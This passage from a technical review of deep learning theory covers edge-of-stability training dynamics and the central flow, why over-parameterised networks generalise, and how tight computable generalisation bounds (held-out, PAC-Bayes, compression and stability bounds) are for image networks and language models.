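This is gradient flow with a penalty on curvature. Below the threshold σ² is zero and the penalty disappears. At the threshold, if the loss gradient would push the sharpness higher, σ² takes the one value that holds it at 2/η:

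σ² = −2 ∇S(w)·∇L(w) / ‖∇S(w)‖²

This amounts to moving downhill after removing the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. The full version handles several directions at the threshold at once. The remaining motion never points uphill, so the loss along the central flow never rises. The learning rate sets both the speed of training and the ceiling on sharpness, so changing it also changes where training goes. The central flow answers the original puzzle better than the traditional proofs do, because it applies at learning rates that people use. However, the loss can still level off above zero, so this doesn't prove that training finds a good fit.

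The argument for the central flow is informal, and the evidence for it is experimental. Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights on six architectures, including an image network, a transformer and Mamba, a newer sequence model. The two generally stayed close, while ordinary gradient flow moved away. The central flow also predicted the size of the jumps, even though the formula for σ² uses no measurements of them. But the central flow takes so much computation that the tests used small networks, a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The central flow becomes less accurate at large learning rates, after big spikes in training, and often with ReLU, which the collision-avoidance networks use.

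Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, identifies conditions under which the central flow should be exact. The loss has the form g + εh, where g is a steep valley and εh is a gentle slope along its floor. In the simplest example, y is both the position along the floor and the curvature of the valley walls. With a learning rate of 0.3, y increases along the slope until it reaches 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7, where it fluctuates and then settles.

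As ε shrinks, three kinds of motion separate into different timescales. Jumps between the walls take a step or two, fluctuations in sharpness take about 1/√ε steps, and travel along the floor takes about 1/ε. If ε is 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Averaging over the faster motions leaves the central flow. Berthier describes this as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence and notes that it fails in some artificial examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues give a rigorous analysis in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), but only for one simple function that they constructed.

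The central flow also leaves out the overshoot and oscillation that occur when the sharpness first reaches the threshold, and instead holds it at exactly 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by giving the size of the jumps its own equation. A larger gap is that nobody can explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first place, although theorists have proved that it does in deep linear networks.

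### Beyond full-batch training

Developers almost always use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness then levels off below 2/η rather than at it, and further below for smaller batches. Work it cites by Andreyev and Beneventano reports that "batch sharpness" does reach 2/η. This is the average curvature of a batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's slope. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* extends the explanation by Damian and colleagues to random batches and derives where the ordinary sharpness should settle.

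An equivalent of the central flow for random batches may not exist. Cohen and colleagues, who proposed the flow, say it is unclear whether stochastic training oscillates around any single predictable path, but they suggest that the loss curve or the network's outputs might still be predictable. Other researchers model stochastic training as a flow with added random noise. Their equations correctly predict that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, while halving the number of steps, leaves the path nearly unchanged. But with full batches the noise vanishes and the equations reduce to ordinary gradient flow, which is wrong at the edge of stability.

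Many developers also use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. In the 2021 experiments with full batches, momentum changed the threshold to which the sharpness rises. For the most common form of momentum, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, where η is the learning rate and β is the share carried over, so a learning rate of 0.02 and a β of 0.9 give 190. The central flow doesn't yet cover momentum, but it covers RMSProp, which gives each weight its own step size, though it is somewhat less accurate there.

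Developers usually train language models with random batches, momentum and a separate step size for each parameter. They usually use cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving the right next fragment a low probability. The central flow is often less accurate with this loss than with squared error. Cohen and colleagues expect the theory to hold for larger networks, since the edge of stability appears at larger scales too, but they didn't have the resources to test it. So the central flow is at best a plausible description of how a large language model trains.

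### Inputs outside the data

All these theories explain how the loss on the training examples falls. Lazy training is the only one that also gives a general formula for what a non-linear network does elsewhere. The output on a new input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(fⱼ − yⱼ)

If K(x, xⱼ) is zero for every training example xⱼ, training never changes the output on x. The network could fit every training image perfectly and still give the arbitrary answer on x that its random starting weights produced. If any of these values is not zero, the formula still gives the network's answer on x, but we can't use it to check whether that answer is right, because it doesn't contain the true answer for x.

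The central flow takes the loss as given and uses no information about the task or the network. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how the curvature penalty affects what a network learns, and the 2021 paper doesn't claim that sharpness is connected to performance on new data. A runway network could have a low training loss because it fits every training image, and still misplace the corners in others. Gradient descent favours some perfect fits over others, which may be why trained networks usually work on new images from the same source, but images of an unfamiliar airport come from a different distribution.

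## Why do networks that can memorise their data still generalise?

In the inequality R(f̂) ≤ R* + A + O + 2S, the finite-data error S is the largest gap between training error and error on new data across all functions the network can represent. If S is small, a network that fits its training data also does well on new data from the same source. Statisticians have known how to bound S since the 1970s. But their bounds are too loose to guarantee anything for large networks, which can fit almost any labels, including random ones. These networks usually do well on new data anyway, and researchers disagree about why.

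### Capacity

Take a single predictor that someone chose before seeing the data. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, so it is usually close to its error on new data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that the two differ by more than ε at 2e^(−2nε²) or less. If F contains N predictors, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

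S ≤ √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

This is a uniform convergence bound. It covers all N predictors at once, so it covers whichever one training returns.

Suppose there are 60,000 training images and δ is 5%. With 1,000 predictors, S is at most 0.9%. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million and the bound on S is 1,360%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 4.4 billion images.

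Many of those settings compute nearly the same function, so counting them exaggerates the network's flexibility. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis counted labellings instead. The VC dimension V of F is the largest number of examples that F can split into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, V is 3, because lines can split three points at the corners of a triangle in every way but cannot do this for any four points. The bound becomes

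S ≤ C √[(V + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where C is a constant. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that such a guarantee exists for every data source exactly when V is finite. V need not match the number of parameters: the curves sin(αx) have only one, but their VC dimension is infinite. For neural networks, V does tend to grow with the number of weights.

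If V is a million and n is 60,000, √(V/n) is about 4, so the bound is again vacuous. A better constant would not help, because S itself can be large. Suppose the source draws uniformly from a million images that the network can label in every possible way. Some setting of the weights is then right on the 60,000 training images and wrong on the other 940,000, so S is at least 94%.

Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the actual training inputs. Give each input a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in F that agrees best with these labels, and average over many random labellings:

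Rad = E max_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

If the functions in a class output +1 or −1, the class has a Rademacher complexity (Rad) of 1 when it can fit every random labelling and 0 when it contains only one function. With high probability, the generalisation gap is at most Rad plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A network might have a huge VC dimension and still have a small Rad on real photographs. Training it on random labels tests whether it does.

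### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran this check on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one and left the images, networks and training settings unchanged. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation (deliberate measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights).

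| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (image network) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (image network) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

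Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit than the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The networks also fitted images made of random noise.

The experiment rules out any explanation that applies equally to both runs. The Inception network had the same architecture, images and training method each time, but its generalisation gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. So the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of the network's function class cannot explain the smaller gap. Neither can uniform stability, which measures how far replacing one example can change the result in the worst case, because it ignores the labels. Nor is it enough to say that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of F, because, as Sterkenburg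 and colleagues point out, the part it reaches includes fits to random labels and so must be large too. Optimisation succeeded in both runs, so, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes, we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that training converges.

Explicit regularisation is not the main reason either. Inception reached 89.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with weight penalties and randomly cropped images, only about three points more than without them. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.84%, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

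The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. A network can also learn something useful while memorising. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels first can help it learn real labels afterwards, but can also hurt because the later layers become too specialised.

### Double descent

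Textbooks used to teach that as a model grows, its test error first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues enlarged models past the smallest size that could fit all the training data. Test error peaked near that size and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent and found it in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles (combinations of several models).

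Linear regression shows how it can happen. Suppose there are n examples with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight settings fit perfectly, so take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. On average, noise in the training labels adds this much squared error on new examples:

- σ² · d/(n − d − 1), if d is less than n − 1
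- σ² · n/(d − n − 1), if d is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, the added error rises from about σ² at 50 features to 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98, then falls to 11σ² at 110, σ² at 200 and 0.1σ² at 1,000. Near 100 features, there is hardly any choice in how to fit the data, and matching every noisy label takes huge weights. With many more features, small adjustments to many weights can fit the noise.

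However, the smallest-weight fit also misses, on average, a share 1 − n/d of the real pattern, which is 90% with 1,000 features. The second descent therefore leads to a good predictor only if the extra features don't dilute the signal. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes double descent to well-chosen preferences among the possible fits, and cites later work in which Belkin and colleagues found curves with any number of peaks. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for several of the non-neural methods, the curve returns to the traditional U shape if one measures model size by the effective number of parameters. They did not address deep networks.

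### When fitting noise is harmless

A model can sometimes fit wrong labels perfectly and still predict well. This is called benign overfitting or benign interpolation. An invented task shows how this can happen. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and consists of 500,001 numbers. The first is a weak signal equal to 0.1 times the true class, and the rest are noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1/500,000. Five of the 50 training examples have the wrong label. One step of gradient descent from zero weights gives weights proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

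The 45 correct labels each add 0.1 to the signal weight and the 5 wrong ones each subtract 0.1, which gives 4. The signal therefore pushes every example's score by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 towards its true class. The noise weights contain a copy of each training example's own noise, which pushes that example's score by about 1 towards its given label. A mislabelled training example scores about 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in favour of its wrong label, so the classifier fits all 50 labels, including the 5 wrong ones. A new example has different noise, which nearly cancels against the copies and changes the score by only about 0.01. This is much smaller than the 0.4 from the signal, so the classifier is right on virtually every new example. With only 50 noise numbers instead of 500,000, the change would be about 1, and about a third of new examples would be misclassified.

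Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out the general conditions for linear regression in 2020. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in k directions and weakly in the rest, and write λᵢ for the variance in direction i. The harm from fitting noise is at most roughly proportional to

k/n + n/R, where R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² over the weak directions

R is the number of weak directions if they all have equal variance, and less if a few have much more variance than the rest. So fitting noise is harmless if there are far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak directions of similar variance than examples. The total variance over all directions must also be small compared with n times the largest variance in any one direction, or the weak directions absorb part of the signal. Classification can work under weaker conditions, because only the sign of the score matters.

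Nobody has shown that realistic deep networks meet conditions like these, and their memorising can be harmful. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily. A team with some misplaced corners in its runway data should therefore expect lower accuracy.

### Where uniform convergence fails

After the random-label experiment, many theorists looked for bounds that depend on the trained weights. A typical bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms together, then divides by the margin and by √n, where n is the number of training examples. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, and the margin is how far the right class's score exceeds the highest wrong one. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep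 learning*, tested such bounds on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained each network until 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of nearly 5 because the spectral norms grew. These networks were trained on one example per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

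They also proved that uniform convergence itself can be the problem, using a linear task similar to the invented one above. Suppose all 50 labels are correct, so the signal weight is 5 and the signal pushes each score by 0.5 towards the right class. Reversing the sign of every noise number in the training set gives a set that was just as likely to occur. But the classifier trained on the original set gets every example in the reversed one wrong, because the memorised noise now pushes each score by 1 towards the wrong class, outweighing the signal's 0.5.

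So for almost any training set, the classifier trained on its mirror image misclassifies the whole set but classifies nearly all new data correctly. Removing functions that do badly on new data from F doesn't help, because this classifier does well on it. Even if F contains only classifiers that training returns, all with an error of at most ε on new data, S is at least 1 − ε.

A non-linear network can behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two 1,000-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network got all of them wrong. *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how the decision boundary bulges around each training point but mostly runs between the spheres elsewhere.

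These results concern particular tasks, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training penalises large weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the results do not conflict with the classical theorem, because uniform convergence can be necessary for learning from every possible data source and still fail to explain why one method works on one source.

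Other theorists have found ways around the argument. In 2020 Jeffrey Negrea and colleagues bounded the error of a stand-in predictor and then related the trained predictor to it. In the invented task, the stand-in could be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero, which belongs to a very small class. In 2021 Frederic Koehler and colleagues applied uniform convergence only to predictors with zero training error, which excludes the mirror-image classifier. With this restriction, they recovered known results on benign overfitting in linear regression. According to the Alignment Forum post, later attempts to escape the argument have had little practical success.

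### Small weights and large margins

When many settings fit the data perfectly, the training process has to select one. In a linear model, every step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so training from zero ends at a combination w of those inputs. Any other perfect fit has the form w + v, where v is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w. Its squared length is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so w is the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for classification with a logistic loss. If a linear boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent gradually turns towards the boundary farthest from the nearest training example.

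This implicit bias can be enough for good predictions. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, to compute a smallest-norm perfect fit to handwritten digits. It misclassified only 1.2% of new digits without regularisation. But when they first processed the images with wavelets, the error halved to 0.6% while the norm rose from about 220 to 390, so a smaller norm does not always mean better predictions. Neither does a larger margin. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, the margin relative to the product of the spectral norms shrank as the training set grew, even though the networks became more accurate.

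In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) doubts that the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions matters much for generalisation. He cites experiments in which full-batch gradient descent did nearly as well as stochastic training. These show only that random batches are unnecessary, since full-batch descent has biases of its own. He also cites experiments in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until some happened to fit the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as conventionally trained ones. This is stronger evidence, because random guessing removes the optimiser's bias, but the method is practical only for small problems. Wilson's explanation is that weight settings that fit the data and generalise take up far more volume than those that fit the data but don't generalise.

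### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and flat minima take up more volume than sharp ones. Wilson reports that, as a network grows past the peak of double descent, the loss curves strongly in fewer directions, and test error falls along with the number of such directions. A connection between flatness and generalisation is also plausible because a network whose weights don't need to be exact can be described more briefly.

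Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the main objection in 2017. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the curvature of the loss but not the function the network computes. For the two-weight network w₁w₂x from the previous section, if the right answer is x, the sharpness of the loss at a perfect fit is w₁² + w₂². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the sharpness is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Zhang and colleagues also note that curvature is the same at every perfect fit of a linear model, so it can't show which fits will generalise.

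Wilson accepts that curvature depends on how the weights are parameterised, but points out that gradient descent and penalties on large weights do too. This dependence shows that flatness alone does not determine generalisation, but it leaves open whether the flat minima that ordinary training finds tend to generalise well.

### Compression

The explanation by compression comes with a theorem. The first bound in this section gave all N predictors an equal share of the failure probability δ. One can instead fix a weight P(f) for each predictor before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and give f the share P(f)δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f then satisfies

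R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √[(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If P(f) halves with each extra bit needed to store f, a network that fits its data and compresses to a small file has low error on new data, regardless of the total number of functions.

This bound passes the random-label test. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so nearly all of them take at least about 166,000 bits to write down. A network that reproduces such labels can't be compressed to a much smaller file, and for a file of that size the bound is 107%, which is vacuous. With true labels the file can be much smaller, and researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds this way. However, Nagarajan and Kolter note that bounds of this kind often apply to a compressed or otherwise modified network rather than the original.

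But the theorem's guarantee comes from singling out a few candidates in advance, not from their simplicity. Suppose an engineer writes down ten enormous lookup tables of arbitrary answers before seeing the data, and gives each a weight of 1/10. If one of them happens to fit the data, it gets an excellent guarantee despite its complexity. The theorem also doesn't explain why gradient descent should find compressible networks.

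### Structure in the data

The random-label experiment changed only the labels, and generalisation disappeared, so any complete explanation has to involve the data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that real photographs have specific statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to them. Classical capacity bounds do not account for these patterns because the bounds have to hold for every possible data distribution.

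The data can't be the whole explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy and the plain three-layer network 52.39%, although both had fitted the true label of every photograph in the same training set. Generalisation also depends on how well the functions a network tends to learn suit the data. Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual bias towards simple functions suits image classification but can hurt on other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

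### Is simplicity the answer?

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. He proposes combining a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. Given points on a straight line, it fits a nearly straight line, and it uses high powers only when it can't fit the data without them, as with random noise. It can therefore fit noise perfectly and still generalise from structured data. He and Pavel Izmailov had already used a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, to reproduce Zhang and colleagues' results for partly random labels.

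Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one had found a precise measure by which these huge networks are simple. Wilson's answer is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Nobody can calculate it in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit, which is enough for the bound. He adds that both large networks and real-world data appear to tend towards low complexity.

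In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues replied that this leaves a gap. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual function that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. They acknowledge the compression bounds but object that these are tight only when functions that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen weights P(f), which is an assumption about the problem. One could defend it by claiming that the world is simple, that people collect data in ways that make simple patterns available, or that simplicity works only in certain domains. They endorse none of these claims and consider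 the question open.

Nobody disputes the compression theorem. It holds even if P(f) is a poor guess about the world, though the bound is then loose. So if a trained network fits its data and compresses well enough, Wilson can certify a low average error without knowing why it compresses. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the certificate doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs compress, and Wilson himself says research into how scale and other factors produce this tendency is at an early stage. An engineer needs that explanation to predict from the architecture and the data whether a runway network will generalise, but can do without it once the network is trained, if the bound is small enough and new images come from the same source.

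## How tight are the generalisation bounds that can be computed?

A generalisation bound is useful only if the limit it places on average error is low. Researchers have been computing such bounds for large networks since 2017. The bounds should be compared with a much simpler method, testing the network on examples held back from training.

### The held-out test bound

Unlike a capacity bound, a held-out test concerns only one network, which the engineers have already fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. With m independent test examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples:

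R(f̂) ≤ test error + √[ln(1/δ) / 2m]

With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the margin above the measured error is 1.2 percentage points. A network that misclassifies 3% of the test images therefore has an error of at most 4.2% on new images from the same source. The margin doesn't depend on the number of weights or the training method. A sharper inequality, which uses the fact that the measured error rate varies less when errors are rare, lowers the 4.2% bound to about 3.5%.

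Walker and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* that more test data brings diminishing returns. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and a margin of 0.1 points takes 1.5 million. The original table could supply that many labelled situations for the collision-avoidance controller, but enough labelled images for the runway network would be hard to get.

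Walker and Lomuscio propose combining testing with formal verification. If a proof shows that the network makes no mistakes in some region of inputs, and half of new data fall in that region, their formula reduces the margin for 10,000 images from 1.2 points to 1.0. The gain is modest, and they assume that the engineer knows how often data fall in the region, which in practice would have to be estimated separately.

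### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds need no held-out data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s, and they work as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. A common choice is a bell curve for each weight, centred on its random starting value.
2. Collect n examples, train, and choose a second distribution Q, called the posterior. This might be a set of narrower bell curves centred on the trained weights.
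3. Measure the training error Rₙ(Q) of a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction.
4. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q. This is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every possible Q then satisfies

R(Q) ≤ Rₙ(Q) + √[(KL + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1)]

A poor choice of prior makes the bound loose but not false.

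The KL divergence measures how precisely the data had to determine the weights. If a weight's bell curve moves by one standard deviation and keeps its width, the weight adds half a nat to the divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the curve keeps its centre but shrinks to a tenth of its width, the weight adds about 1.8 nats. A weight whose curve doesn't change adds nothing, so a network can have millions of such weights without loosening the bound.

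The compression bound from the previous section is essentially a special case of this one, in which P covers a list of networks and Q puts all its probability on a single network f. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(f)). When the weights are continuous and P is a bell curve, the KL divergence is infinite if Q puts all its probability on a single setting of the weights, which is why the bound applies to a randomised network.

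The proof is short. For weights w, let g(w) be the amount by which error on new data exceeds training error, or zero if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality implies that for any fixed w, the quantity exp(2(n − 1)g²) averages at most n over all possible training sets. Since P doesn't depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P then exceeds n/δ for at most a share δ of training sets. For all the others, we can switch from P to Q with a general inequality that holds for any quantity X:

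average of X under Q ≤ KL + ln(average of e^X under P)

Setting X = 2(n − 1)g² shows that the average of g² under Q is at most (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)). The square of the average of g is never more than the average of g², so taking the square root gives the bound.

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples, the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, the training error is 3% and δ is 5%. Then ln(n/δ) is 14, the square-root term is 20.4%, and the bound on the error is about 23%. A sharper form of the theorem, which has to be solved numerically, gives about 15%. Both bounds are far above the 4.2% from the held-out test. For the square-root form to match the test's margin of 1.2 points, the KL divergence would have to be about 4 nats.

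### The first non-vacuous numbers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, only to distinguish 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then ran gradient descent on a version of the PAC-Bayes bound, adjusting the centre and width of the bell curve from which each weight was drawn.

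| Network | Weights | Test error, original network | Test error, randomised network | KL (nats) | Bound, randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

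In the first row, the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats per weight, so the data hardly constrained most of the weights. This fits Dziugaite and Roy's hypothesis that gradient descent finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are almost as good. With random labels, the KL divergence is about 40 times as large and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

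But for true labels, the bound is about five or six times the measured error. It also applies to the randomised network, which makes roughly twice as many mistakes as the network that ordinary training produced. Dziugaite and Roy note that extending the bound from the randomised network to an ordinary one may need extra structure.

### Networks that certify themselves

A prior centred on random weights is far from any trained network. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) therefore train the prior on part of the data, train the posterior on all of it, and calculate the bound on the part not used to train the prior. They also train with versions of the bound that are tighter when errors are rare. They call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a network and to give a reasonably tight bound on its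 error.

*PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), from the same project, mentions initial tests on CIFAR-10 photographs in which the bound was three times the measured error. The 2020 paper reports much tighter bounds than earlier work on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but its new training objectives helped only with the digits.

A follow-up paper, *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021), compared this method with held-out testing on four datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples, and again after discarding up to 98% of the data. Holding out 10% of the data for testing reduced the conventional networks' accuracy when data were scarce. The self-certified networks did not have this problem, and their bounds were competitive with the held-out ones. These networks were still randomised, but their measured error was close to that of a fixed network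 at the centre of the posterior.

These bounds are tight partly because they use the same idea as a held-out test. In the 2021 experiments, the prior had already been trained on 50% to 80% of the data. If the second stage of training had changed nothing, the KL divergence would have been zero, and the formula would have been close to a held-out bound on the remaining examples. The KL divergence adds a penalty when the network learns from those examples too.

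### Compressed language models

Language models raise two further problems. First, their usual loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and this loss has no upper limit. Theorists cap it by smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a small share of uniform guessing. Second, the tokens in a document depend on each other, so only whole documents count as independent examples. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

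Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights and trains only a short list of numbers. A fixed random matrix expands this list into the entries of thin matrices, whose products give the changes to the model's weights. Storing the trained model takes only the short list and the recipe for the random parts. However, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that the method has to compress the model more than a hundredfold, which severely damages its performance. The bound therefore applies to a model that performs too badly to be worth deploying.

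Lotfi and colleagues then treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). Their bound limits the model's average loss on next tokens drawn afresh for the contexts in the training text. There are far more tokens than documents, so the model needs much less compression. But the bound covers only those training contexts, so it does not guarantee performance on new documents.

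Finzi and colleagues tightened this approach and applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models. Rather than shrink the models drastically, they rounded each parameter to a few bits, as developers often do to save memory. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and b bits per parameter, the complexity is approximately

C = (N/D) · b · ln 2

For a vocabulary of V tokens, the expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

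C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the increase in training loss from rounding

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with one parameter per 20 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, compared with a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 3.8 means about 2%.

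So the bound is not vacuous, but Finzi and colleagues say that the observed gap is usually extremely small compared with the rest of the loss. They calculated bounds for Pythia models with 70 million parameters or more, with weights rounded to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed. The bounds were tighter for larger models because their loss varied less and rounding increased it less. The two largest terms in the bound did not fall, since all the models had about the same number of parameters per token.

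Finzi and colleagues give another argument that these terms should eventually fall. They add up how much the loss on each token during training exceeded the final model's loss on that token. This total is roughly an upper limit on the information that training puts into the model. For Pythia, it grew only as √N, so the information per token falls as models grow. At these sizes, the argument gives worse bounds than counting bits, but they expect it to give better ones at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the models contain so little information.

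### Stability

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are based on the result of training, while stability bounds are based on how much that result depends on any single example. A training method has uniform stability ε if replacing one example, in any training set, never changes the loss on any input by more than ε. For example, suppose the method returns the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance from that average to another number in the same range. Replacing one of the n numbers moves the average by at most 1/n, which changes the loss by at most 2/n, so the method has uniform stability 2/n.

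The generalisation gap, averaged over all possible training sets, is at most ε. Suppose one network is trained on the original data and another is trained after a fresh example z′ replaces a training example z, so that z′ is new data for the first network and training data for the second. Because z and z′ come from the same source, the average difference between the two networks' losses on z′ equals the average gap between loss on new data and loss on training data. Stability limits this difference to ε.

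ε is hard to calculate for a neural network. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent is stable when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), its slope never exceeds some L, and the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the largest possible sharpness. Their ε is 2L²/n times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. But the loss of a deep network isn't convex, and Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training typically drives the sharpness up to 2 divided by the learning rate, which is the limit of the third condition.

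### Certifying the whole training run

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) proposes following the training run to compute a bound on the effect of replacing training examples. It uses a method called Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight instead of a single value. These limits contain every value the weight could have reached if someone had replaced up to k training examples with anything.

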